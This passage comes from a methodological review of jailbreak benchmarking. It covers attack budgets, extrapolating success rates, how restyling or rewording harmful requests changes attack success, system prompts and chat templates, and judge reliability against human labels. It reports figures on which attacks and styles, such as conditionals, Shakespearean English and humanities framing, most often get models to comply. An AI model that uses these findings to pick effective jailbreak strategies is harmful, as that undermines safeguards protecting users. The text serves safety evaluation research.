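He and colleagues checked whether a few unusual requests had produced these patterns by redrawing the list of requests at random 2,000 times for two of the models and recalculating the curves, which kept their broad shapes. They did not check how much the results vary when the attacks are run again or another judge is used, and there are signs that this variation is large. With 100 calls against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests but on 47 percent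 of the JailbreakBench requests. When the researchers replaced one small attacker model with another of similar size, the HarmBench figure rose from 0 to 22 percent. The same replacement raised the average HarmBench success rate of another attack, AutoDAN, from 27.7 to 49.0 percent. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same protocol with the same number of calls and still get quite different rates for what both call the same attack.

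### Predicting the rate at a large budget

Measuring a whole curve with a thousand attempts on each of 159 requests takes 159,000 responses for one attack on one model. Feng and colleagues try to predict the success rate at large numbers of attempts from the first hundred attempts or fewer.

The simplest method treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success per attempt, p, and calculates the probability of at least one success in N attempts. It fails for requests with no successes so far, because it predicts that they will never succeed. If p is actually 0.005, there is a 61 percent chance that 100 attempts all fail, but less than a 1 percent chance that 1,000 do. If many requests were like this, the predicted success rate would be much too low.

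Feng and colleagues instead fit their beta distribution of p to the whole list, choosing the two parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is small, and not that it is zero. At large budgets, the result depends mainly on how many requests have a p near zero, which the first parameter (call it s) governs. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−s). Given a measured rate at n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

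ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^s.

For example, Best-of-N succeeded on 83.3 percent of the requests against GPT-4.1 mini after 200 attempts, and the fitted s was 0.37. The formula predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.167 × 0.2^0.37, or about 91 percent, after 1,000 attempts. The measured rate was 92.6 percent.

The tests covered 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, with 10,000 attempts on every request to establish the true curves of success rate against number of attempts. When the method used the first 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the simple method. Its largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5 percent and the true rate was 88.6 percent.

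An average error below two points is small enough to distinguish most of the attacks in the table above. However, the beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in only nine of the 12 cases, and the errors tend to be underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is. The basic model also implies that every request eventually succeeds, since no p is exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds and the curve levels off below 100 percent, but a hundred attempts are hardly enough to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in ten thousand. The model also assumes that attempts on a request are independent, which suits Best-of-N but not PAIR or TAP, where each prompt depends on earlier responses.

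### What the budget should count

Giving attacks the same number of calls makes them comparable in only one resource. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure computation instead. They add up the arithmetic operations of the target model, the attacker model and the judge, and calculate how many an attack needs on average to break half of the requests. On one target, a version of the open model Tulu 3 8B, the two measures ranked two attacks differently. With ten calls, PAIR succeeded on 75 percent of the HarmBench requests, and an attack that picks templates at random succeeded on 67 percent. But to reach 50 percent, PAIR needed 79.9 trillion operations per request, about twice the template attack's 40.9 trillion.

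The differences can be much larger. PAIR, the template attack and a search attack all reached a 100 percent success rate within ten steps against the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training. A table of success rates at ten steps would show them as equal, but the search attack used over six times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50 percent, because each of its steps tries many candidate prompts on the model.

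He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot work out the computation inside a closed model such as GPT-4o, but can always count calls. They add that the two measures are not interchangeable, since repeated harmful requests may get an attacker's account suspended however little computation they use. This is a good reason to count calls for closed models. But He and colleagues acknowledge that the number of calls doesn't reflect the length of the prompts, the price of access or the human labour that went into the templates.

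Calls to the attacker model are a third budget, which He and colleagues track separately. On Llama 3.1 8B and JailbreakBench, ReNeLLM reached a 60 percent success rate with a single call to the target, but it called its attacker model 17.5 times per request on average. To reach the same rate, PAIR needed up to 13 calls to the target but only 7.1 to the attacker model. At 90 percent, ReNeLLM needed four target calls and 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 and 20.0. ReNeLLM looked best at every budget in the table, but its heavier use of the attacker model makes it the more demanding attack for anyone with plenty of access to the target and little computing power of their own.

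*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and the number of steps into one score. A successful attack scores 1 if it needs no extra steps and gradually less as the number of steps increases, down to a minimum of 0.8. A failed attack scores 0. Suppose one attack succeeds on 80 percent of requests with no extra steps, and another succeeds on 95 percent but always needs the maximum number of steps. The first scores 0.80 and the second 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the minimum were 0.9, the second would score 0.86 and rank higher. The ranking therefore depends on the minimum the researcher chose, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot recalculate it with a different minimum.

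A curve avoids this problem but does not always rank the attacks. If one attack's curve lies above another's at every budget, the first attack is stronger for that resource. If the curves cross, which attack is stronger depends on the attacker's budget. Researchers can still report where the curves cross, which is more useful than comparing the attacks at one arbitrary budget.

### Variants of one attack

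Even with a fixed budget, "the attack" is usually a family of versions with different templates and settings, and papers tend to report the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to go with it. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* is the gap between the best and the mean success rate as a share of the best:

VSM = (best − mean) / best.

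It is 0 when all versions do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many versions succeeds. *Union Coverage* is the share of requests for which at least one version succeeded.

PAIR was tested in nine versions, which combined three templates with one, two or three rounds of revision. Each version was run on 100 HarmBench requests. Against the open model Mistral 7B, the best version succeeded on 69 percent of requests and the nine averaged 39.7 percent, so VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69 = 0.425. Union Coverage, the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded, was 88 percent. Reporting only the 69 percent would overstate how well a typical version works and leave out the additional requests an attacker could succeed on by trying all nine.

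Most of the 0.425 VSM comes from averaging over different numbers of rounds rather than from the choice of template. The nine versions include some with one round and some with three, and success rose with every round. The three versions with three rounds had a mean success rate of 59 percent, which gives a VSM of only (69 − 59)/69 = 0.14.

Union Coverage has a similar weakness. Each template had three rounds, so the three together had three times as many attempts as the best one alone. Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other because they break different requests. But running the best template three times could also have broken more requests. Its success rate would have reached 97 percent if every request had the same 0.69 chance of breaking on each run, and stayed at 69 percent if every outcome were fixed. The 88 percent observed for the three templates together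 lies between these figures, so the improvement could come from using different templates, from repetition or from both. The researchers ran each version only once, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

Their second case is an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in it. They ran 36 versions against Mistral 7B. The best version succeeded on 81 percent of requests, the mean was 15.9 percent (a VSM of 0.80), and every request succeeded with at least one version. The mean depends heavily on which versions the researchers included. The six most successful averaged about 66 percent, and on those alone VSM would be 0.19. In all six, the code left every letter unchanged, so the attack's highest success rate came from versions that did not disguise the request. Plain requests also did well on Llama 2.

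Maple and colleagues are right that a best result on its own is incomplete. The most useful part of their proposal is the request that papers publish the rate for every version. With those rates and the number of attempts for each, readers can calculate whichever summary suits their question. VSM by itself can be compared between papers only if both define the set of versions in the same way.

### From ranking attacks to ranking models

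Most of these experiments were designed to compare attacks. They show that the order of attacks can change with the budget, the attacker model and the version. This doesn't establish that the order of the *models* changes too, because a budget that favors one attack might favor it equally against every model.

In some cases the order of models changes with the number of attempts. Using fitted curves, Feng and colleagues estimated that a single Best-of-N attempt succeeds about 5 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 15 percent on GPT-4.1 mini, according to the HarmBench classifier. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6 percent for Llama and 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts. Compared with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama has fewer requests on which attempts often succeed, but also fewer on which they almost never do. With the study's other judge,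 the two models' rates after 1,000 attempts were nearly equal, at 88.0 and 88.6 percent.

The choice of attack can matter more than the budget. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b with the same HarmBench requests, the same judge and up to 100 calls. Best-of-N succeeded more often against gpt-oss-120b (71.0 percent of requests, versus 54.5 percent for GPT-4o), while TAP succeeded more often against GPT-4o (85.0 percent versus 22.5 percent). The same reversal appeared on JailbreakBench, so the particular set of requests probably doesn't explain it. gpt-oss-120b had the lower rate under nine of the 11 attacks on HarmBench. But ReNeLLM, the strongest attack against both models, succeeded on 98.5 percent of requests against GPT-4o and 97.0 percent against gpt-oss-120b, so someone who expects a capable attacker has little reason to prefer either.

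Safety training can produce the same kind of reversal within one model. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with a version given extra safety training. With ten calls, the extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98 to 75 percent and hardly affected the template attack's (86 and 83 percent), but it raised the search attack's from 36 to 67 percent. They attribute this to training on harmful prompts in ordinary language, which the search attack's prompts do not resemble. Under PAIR, the original model was also more robust at low levels of computation, but the retrained model became the more robust one as computation increased.

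Other comparisons in the same study were stable. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3 at four successive stages of training, and the ranking was the same under all three attacks. The base model was the easiest to break, the version after the first round of training was the hardest, and the two later versions fell between them. Rankings also changed little when they repeated their experiments on JailbreakBench. The rank correlation with HarmBench was at least 0.91 on every measure, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two benchmarks share some requests, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between independent benchmarks.

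## Experiments that change the wording and format of the request

Most benchmark requests are short, blunt orders to produce something harmful. A model may refuse them because it recognises the harm or because it recognises the style, and rewriting the requests in another style can help show which. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and on versions rewritten as humanities exercises, such as literary analysis or theological debate. They intended the rewrites to keep the same harmful goal. Attacks succeeded 3.84 percent of the time with the original requests and 55.14 percent with the rewrites.

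The increase differed greatly between developers. The rate for Anthropic's three models rose by about 14 points, to 16.7 percent, while the rate for Moonshot AI's single model, Kimi K2.5, rose by 72.5 points, to 74.1 percent. Subtracting the increases gives rates on the original requests of about 2.7 percent for Anthropic and 1.6 percent for Moonshot. That one-point gap in Moonshot's favor is too small to establish that the ranking reversed, but a tester who used only the original requests would have missed Anthropic's 57-point advantage on the rewrites.

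### Main effects and interactions

A style has a *main effect* if it changes the rates of models in general. It has an *interaction* with the model if the size or direction of the change depends on the model. Suppose model E gives harmful answers to 2 percent of direct requests and model F to 6 percent. If restyling added 25 percentage points to both rates, F's rate would be four points higher than E's in any mixture of direct and restyled requests, so the benchmark's style would change the rates but not the ranking.

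Now suppose that restyling raises E's rate to 60 percent and F's to 30 percent. The ranking then depends on the mixture:

| Share of restyled requests | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 31% | 18% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

If w is the share of requests that are restyled, E's attack success rate is 2 + 58w percent and F's is 6 + 24w percent. The rates are equal when w is about 12 percent. Two benchmark builders who collect the same harmful goals but restyle 10 percent and 15 percent of them would therefore rank these models in opposite orders, even with perfect judges and unlimited requests.

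Models can keep the same ranking even when their success rates rise by different amounts. In the logistic model, suppose that restyling raises the difficulty of every item by 4 for all models, with a discrimination of 1. A model with a success rate of 1 percent then goes to 36 percent, and one with a rate of 4 percent goes to 69 percent. The increases are 35 and 65 points, but the order is the same and the effect on the trait scale is equal. This is easier to see in the odds (successes per failure), which the shift multiplies by the same number for both models. In the humanities benchmark, the rewrites multiplied the odds by about 7 for Anthropic's models and by about 175 for Moonshot's. These figures are rough because the success rates for the originals were very low, but they are too far apart to come from one common shift in difficulty.

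### What the humanities rewrites changed

The rewrites change both the style of each request and the task it sets. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, first recast each request, and the researchers then placed the result inside a template that gives the target model an analytical task. A model might comply because the wording is unfamiliar, because the task draws attention away from the harm, or both. Galisai and colleagues designed the benchmark to exploit both weaknesses, so their results cannot separate the two. To separate them, they would need two more versions of each request, one in the new style without the added task and one with the task in plain words.

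The scoring may also inflate the attack success rates on the rewrites. Three models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, voted on each response. They saw the response without the request and had instructions to mark it as unsafe when in doubt. Most responses to the originals were probably refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe. A long analysis of a sinister text is harder to judge, even if it would not help anyone do harm, so the false positive rate is likely to be higher on the rewrites. Testing harmless texts in the same formats would have shown how much higher. The style of a response can mislead judges too. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding wrappers to a response can flip a safety judge's verdict even when the content is unchanged.

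All three judges were also among the 31 targets, and DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote the rewrites. It does not seem to have benefited, because its attack success rate on the rewrites was 74.5 percent, one of the higher ones. But the overlap makes the comparison between developers harder to trust, as does averaging by developer. OpenAI's average of about 42 percent includes GPT-5.4 mini at 22.5 percent and gpt-oss-20b at 59.5 percent, so the average depends on which models the researchers included.

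These flaws probably inflate the 55 percent figure. They are less likely to explain why the rate ranged from 9.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash with the same rewrites and judges. A bias in the judges would have to differ enormously between models to produce a gap that large.

### Styles already present in benchmarks

Ordinary benchmark requests also have a style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o cut 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, down to their harmful core, using only words from the original. For example, "create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". Of the 36 models they tested, 32 had a higher attack success rate on the full requests than on the cores. The difference was largest for Mistral's models and small or negative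 for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that style inflates published rates, but their shortened prompts lose more than style. A bare noun phrase isn't a request, and a model can reasonably answer it with a dictionary definition. One of the examples they gave GPT-4o shortens a question about plagiarising academic work without getting caught to "Plagiarize academic work", which leaves out the goal of avoiding detection.

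A second experiment avoids this problem by adding styles instead of removing them. It used 50 harmful goals and requested the answer to each in six styles. Averaged over the 36 models, the success rate rose by 28.7 percentage points for Shakespearean English, 13.4 for a news story, 10.2 for a poem, 5.1 for a legal document, 3.5 for computer code and 1.5 for a list. The legal style raised the rate for only 16 of the 36 models and lowered it or left it unchanged for the other 20. Some of this variation is chance, since with 50 requests a single response moves a model's rate by two points. Even so, an average increase of five points is a poor guide to how a style will affect a particular model.

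Differences in training can produce such interactions. Xiao and colleagues trained models further on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style and then sent them harmful requests in the same style. Training on the legal style raised the success rate of legal-style requests by 56.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 43.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Training on the news style raised the success rate of news-style requests by 34.2 points for Llama and 1.6 points for Gemma. When 50 examples of refusals in the legal style were mixed into the legal-style training, Llama's rate fell by 8.6 points instead of rising. A developer whose safety training happens to match a benchmark's style could therefore get a much better score than an equally careful developer whose training does not.

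Benchmarks may also make refusal too easy by using alarming words. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed such words from requests and tested ten models on the rewritten versions. The mean attack success rate rose from 3.86 to 87.54 percent on AdvBench and from 10.55 to 79.10 percent on HarmBench. But the rewrites also move people and institutions into invented settings such as a game world, and an answer about a game may not serve the original purpose. Their criticism of the datasets is better supported. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45 percent of AdvBench's requests nearly duplicate another one, so the benchmark repeatedly tests the same few phrasings.

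Making requests more realistic can also raise refusals. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote prompts that looked like a test to look like real use, which raised refusals by 12.8 percent on average. The models' behaviour changed by very different amounts, clearly in a GPT model with 120 billion parameters but hardly at all in the 20-billion-parameter version. The style of a benchmark can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it would be in use.

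### Tone, grammar and paraphrase

Smaller changes in wording avoid some of these difficulties because it is easier to keep the goal of the request the same. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) put harmful requests into 11 tones, such as polite, fearful and threatening. They made one set with fixed templates and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the requests freely for another. On 200 HarmBench requests, the average attack success rate across 16 models was 10.4 percent for the originals, 19.8 percent for the templated versions and 36.1 percent for the free rewrites.

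Most of this increase seems to come from the number of attempts. In the paper's separate results for each tone, the most successful of the 11 averages 13.8 percent on HarmBench, and the mean across all 11 is 7.4 percent, below the rate for the original requests. Counting a restyled request as a success whenever any of its 11 versions worked would explain these figures. If so, the paper compares one attempt at each original request with 11 attempts at its restyled versions, and choosing the best single tone in advance would raise the success rate by only about three points.

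The comparison between models is more reliable, because every model received the same 11 templates. The attack success rate for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 7.0 percent on the original HarmBench requests to 62.0 percent with the templates, while the rate for Cohere's Command R+ went from 25.5 to 26.0 percent. Out of 200 requests, attacks on Llama succeeded on 37 fewer than attacks on Command R+ with the original wording, and on 72 more with the templates. Neither gap is small, so this reversal is clearer than the one between Anthropic and Moonshot.

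Changing only the grammar of a request can also change the success rate. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all of them commands, as statements, conditionals, several kinds of question and other forms. They drew ten responses to each version from each of 16 open models and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful. Conditionals had the highest success rate on every model, exceeding commands by between 15 points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Because the size of the increase varies by model, a benchmark written in conditionals would probably rank some of these models differently from one written in commands.

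Klerings and colleagues also found a likely cause. A feature in a small Gemma model is active when a sentence is a command. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another grammatical form. Amplifying randomly chosen features changed only 18 percent of those answers. The training data of three open models contained far more commands than other forms, and making the data more varied reduced the worst-case attack success rate from 85 to 8 percent. A benchmark made up of commands therefore tests these models on the form that was most common in their training data.

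Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, did not find one form that was worst for every model. They took 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and prepared four other versions of each: a paraphrase, an indirect question, a translation into Chinese and a mixture of the two languages. Five models received identical texts at temperature 0. These are the percentages of requests that drew a harmful answer:

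| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect question | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

DeepSeek-V3 was the least safe model on the original requests and the second safest on indirect questions. Of the 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, only six were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and most were decreases. Yet every model had requests that failed in one form but not in another. Repetition alone does not explain this, because repeating the original requests five times on two of the models at temperature 0 produced no new failures.

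Part of the fall in DeepSeek's rate may come from softened requests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect questions, and the judge rated only 82 percent of them as keeping the original intent, against 92 to 94 percent for the other forms. But softer requests should lower every model's rate, and the rates of the two OpenAI models rose slightly on the same texts. An interaction between model and wording is still the best explanation for most of the 12-point fall, though it may depend on DeepSeek having written the questions.

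The judge's criteria can also determine whether a style appears to raise or lower the attack success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 62 percent of indirect questions, compared with 71 percent of the originals, but it also gave fewer harmful answers and more harmless ones. Counting every response without a refusal as a success would have shown a higher attack success rate for the indirect questions.

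Other results confirm that rewording requests can raise or lower attack success rates. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, has 20 rewordings of its requests, including questions, slang, misspellings and persuasive appeals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports results for all 20 on 17 systems. GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0 percent of the original requests and 26.1 percent of the slang versions. Part of this nine-point gap may be chance, because slang had the highest of the 20 rates. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), paraphrasing HarmBench requests lowered the overall rate for six of seven models, but paraphrasing raised it on another benchmark, WildGuard. The paper's explanation is that WildGuard's prompts are long and adversarial, so paraphrasing changes their framing.

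### System prompts and chat templates

The text around a request also affects the result. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, asking for clarification or refusing. They wanted to know whether a prompt helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it readier to refuse both. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA is the share of harmless ones, then

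d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals distinguish better between the two kinds of request. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed c. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that favour answering and 0.302 with prompts that favour refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. The average d′ changed little, and its changes were less consistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this drop in c raises refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 percent and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 percent. If every harmful request the model doesn't refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate falls from 26 to 18 percent, although the model is no better at recognising harm.

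This looks mostly like a main effect, which supports comparisons that use one system prompt throughout. Rates obtained under different system prompts are harder to compare, because the eight-point difference is larger than the gap between many competing models. The evidence for a uniform effect is also incomplete, because Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistical analysis has no term for an interaction between model and prompt. It shows that the effect had the same direction across models but doesn't test whether it had the same size. They also tested the three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

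A chat template is the markup that software places around each turn of a conversation to match the format used in the model's training. Most open models carry their template in the model file, but some leave it to the software that runs them, so two laboratories could test the same model in different formats without noticing. *ASCII Attack* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the template's effect on one such model, Gemma 4 31B, by running 640 test cases with and without it. Without the template, three quarters of the responses were degenerate text, and the judges scored much of this text as successful attacks, so a broken format can produce a high success rate even when the responses are useless to an attacker. Scoring responses by matching refusal phrases gave an apparent effect of 52.5 points, three to six times the effect measured with any of the judges. *ASCII Attack* rightly concludes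 that none of these numbers estimates the template's effect on safety.

Templates can also carry safety instructions. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), combining a safety-oriented template and system prompt raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5 percent on average, and the models still refused no harmless ones. An attack success rate measured on the bare model may therefore overstate the risk from a product built on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends that safety studies report their templates and test reasonable format changes. Its main evidence comes from ability tests, where small formatting changes moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 points. It treats a similar effect on safety scores as unproven.

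### A nuisance or a part of safety

Whether a benchmark should control for style depends on what its builders want to measure. Xiao and colleagues treat style as separate from the harmful goal. On this view, a good benchmark keeps style from affecting the ranking, just as a good mathematics test keeps difficult vocabulary from affecting the scores. Galisai and colleagues call robustness to style a core feature of safety. On their view, a model that refuses a blunt request but complies when the same request is written in a literary style has not learned to avoid the harm, and a benchmark that removed the style would miss this failure.

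If style is a nuisance variable, it is better to write each request in several formats, give every model all of them and average the results than to use one format throughout. A single format makes the test uniform, but no format is neutral. A plain command is itself a style, and the results from Klerings and colleagues suggest that safety training works best on it. When format affects two models as differently as it does models E and F, the choice of format determines which model wins. If several formats are used, they are a sample, like the requests, so the uncertainty in the average should include the variation between formats. Five formats are a small sample, however many requests each one contains.

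If robustness to style is part of safety, an equal average over whatever formats the researchers thought of makes little sense. The mix of formats is part of what is being estimated, and it should reflect the requests that the model will face. For accidental misuse by ordinary users, the share of restyled requests should match what users actually write, which would give elaborate literary exercises very little weight. A determined attacker will look for a format that works, so the relevant figure is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds in at least one format, with the same number of attempts for every model. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaces DeepSeek-V3 as the least safe of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

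This second view also has a problem, because a low attack success rate on restyled requests can have causes other than good judgement. A weak model may not understand a disguised request, and a cautious one may refuse anything that looks odd. Zhou and colleagues checked for excess caution by rewording 250 harmless prompts. Depending on the model, between 6 and 18 percent of the prompts got an answer in their original wording but a refusal in at least one reworded form. Benchmarks that count robustness to style as safety therefore need harmless requests in the same styles and a way to check that the model understood the task.

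Both views support reporting a separate rate for each format, as Xiao and colleagues also recommend, so that readers can apply their own weights. A single blended score for models E and F would hide the fact that their order depends on how the formats are weighted. Testing more formats takes more work, but the first few provide most of the information. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, testing a single form identified on average 53 percent of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three identified 85 percent. Three of the five forms came from the same translation software, so a more varied set would probably need more than three to reach 85 percent.

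## Checks of automated judges against people and against each other

Translating harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to one judge and in 4 of 150 according to another. The figures come from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran eight attacks with 50 AdvBench requests on each of three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B). They scored the results with keyword matching, with a trained classifier that Huang and colleagues had used to study decoding settings, and with the language model Qwen3 30B following StrongREJECT's written instructions. Under the Qwen3 30B judge, a response counted as a success if its StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.5, which requires the ratings for specificity and convincingness to total at least 7 out of 10, so two middle ratings are not enough.

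These are the successes out of 150 for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Repeated rewriting | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| Layered fiction | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Persuasion ranked seventh under keyword matching and first under Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, the judge is to treat a response that offers no specific help as a refusal.

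The strictest of the three judges varied with the attack, so no single correction factor could make their counts agree. For layered fiction, the classifier found no successes and Qwen3 found 56, while for translation the classifier found 94 and Qwen3 found 4. Keyword matching usually counted the most successes, but for persuasion against Vicuna it counted 46 out of 50 and Qwen3 counted all 50, so Qwen3 gave a high score to at least four responses that contained a stock refusal phrase.

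Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for these responses, so the table cannot show which judge was right. Qwen3 30B also wrote the persuasion prompts, which may have helped that attack rank first. But the same model guided PAIR's search and still counted fewer than half as many PAIR successes as the classifier did.

The number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking even when the judge stays the same. With Qwen3 judging attacks on Vicuna, rewriting at first had a success rate of 64 percent, compared with 32 percent for layered fiction. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed the fiction template five responses instead of one and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one. Fiction rose to 66 percent and rewriting fell to 16 percent. Running fewer searches reduced both the number of rewriting attempts and the number of starting points, so the experiment can't separate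 their effects.

More attempts also widen the gap between judges. Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 a hundred times at temperature 0.8 and counted the requests with at least one successful response. The success rate was 100 percent by keyword matching, 80 percent by the classifier and 50 percent by Qwen3, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42 percent. With one response per request, the rate had been zero by all three automated judges. Keyword matching counts a request as a success if even one of its hundred responses lacks a listed phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent.

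Published comparisons of attacks often mix judges in this way. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compares the success rates of attacks under their own judges with their rates when three judges must all agree. Requiring unanimity is bound to lower the rates, but they fell most for the attacks whose own judges were the most permissive, so part of the apparent gap between attacks came from the judges.

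### Human labels

People have to read the responses to determine which judge is right. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models under 17 attacks, and took the median rating on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching scored the responses 0.48 above the human median, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge were each about 0.01 above it, and OpenAI's moderation filter was 0.16 below it.

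Keyword matching also ranked the attacks badly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rank correlation between its order and the human order was −0.39, so the attacks it rated highest tended to be among the less useful ones. The correlation was 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues explain keyword matching's poor ranking by showing that attacks which suppress refusals also make the answers worse. They ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety training, which was therefore unlikely to refuse. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the least useful answers from Dolphin. These attacks also lowered GPT-4o's marks on ordinary exam questions.

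*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. It covers five attacks (counting repeated sampling of responses to plain requests as one), four open target models and 100 HarmBench requests, with about 6,600 human labels. People marked a response as harmful if the model complied at least partly, even if the instructions would not work. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges did little better than guessing. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58 percent of those from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

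These figures depend heavily on how the responses were chosen. People labelled only responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, because most of the others were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. This removed nearly all the easy cases. Suppose an experiment produces 1,000 responses, of which 800 are plain refusals that every judge recognises. A judge that correctly classifies only 54 percent of the other 200 still classifies 91 percent of all 1,000 correctly. The audit shows that judges are poor at sorting responses that one judge has already marked as harmful, but it doesn't show that their verdicts in general are no better than random.

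The labels give the StrongREJECT judge's *precision*, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed. Of the responses it flagged, people labeled 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so its precision was 22 percent (the paper prints 78 percent beside the harmful count, which doesn't match its own numbers). Different criteria are unlikely to explain such a low figure, because people labeled even unworkable instructions harmful.

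Low precision in this audit is still compatible with the good results Souly and colleagues reported for their judge. A judge might catch 90 percent of real successes and wrongly flag 1 percent of failures. If 3 responses in 1,000 are really harmful, that judge flags about 13, of which fewer than 3 are real, so its precision is 21 percent. Best-of-N had up to 10,000 tries per request in this audit, and an attack that produces many failures for each success gives even a good judge many chances to flag a failure as a success.

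*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one of its comparisons, this moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest. The correction removes false positives but cannot restore successes that the judge missed, so it can only lower a rate. Models C and D from the formal argument both have a true rate of 0.50, but their corrected rates are 0.38 and 0.45. C still looks safer than D because the judge misses more of C's successes.

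To estimate the misses, people also have to label a random sample of the responses that the judge rejected. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a procedure for estimating both the true and the false positive rate from a small human-labelled set. If people check 300 rejected responses and find no harmful ones, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of misses among all rejected responses runs from 0 to 1.3 percent. For a test with one response per request, that limits the error from misses to about one percentage point. The limit is less reassuring for an attack with thousands of tries per request, because 1 percent of the rejected responses could include a success on nearly every request.

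The audit also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22 percent chance of being a real success, at least one of five would be real 71 percent of the time. But judges are much less accurate on some requests than on others, so five flags on one request may repeat the same mistake. Another proposal is to keep only the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raises their average accuracy to 70 percent. Part of that gain arises because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy, so accuracy would probably be lower on new responses to those requests.

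### The style of the response

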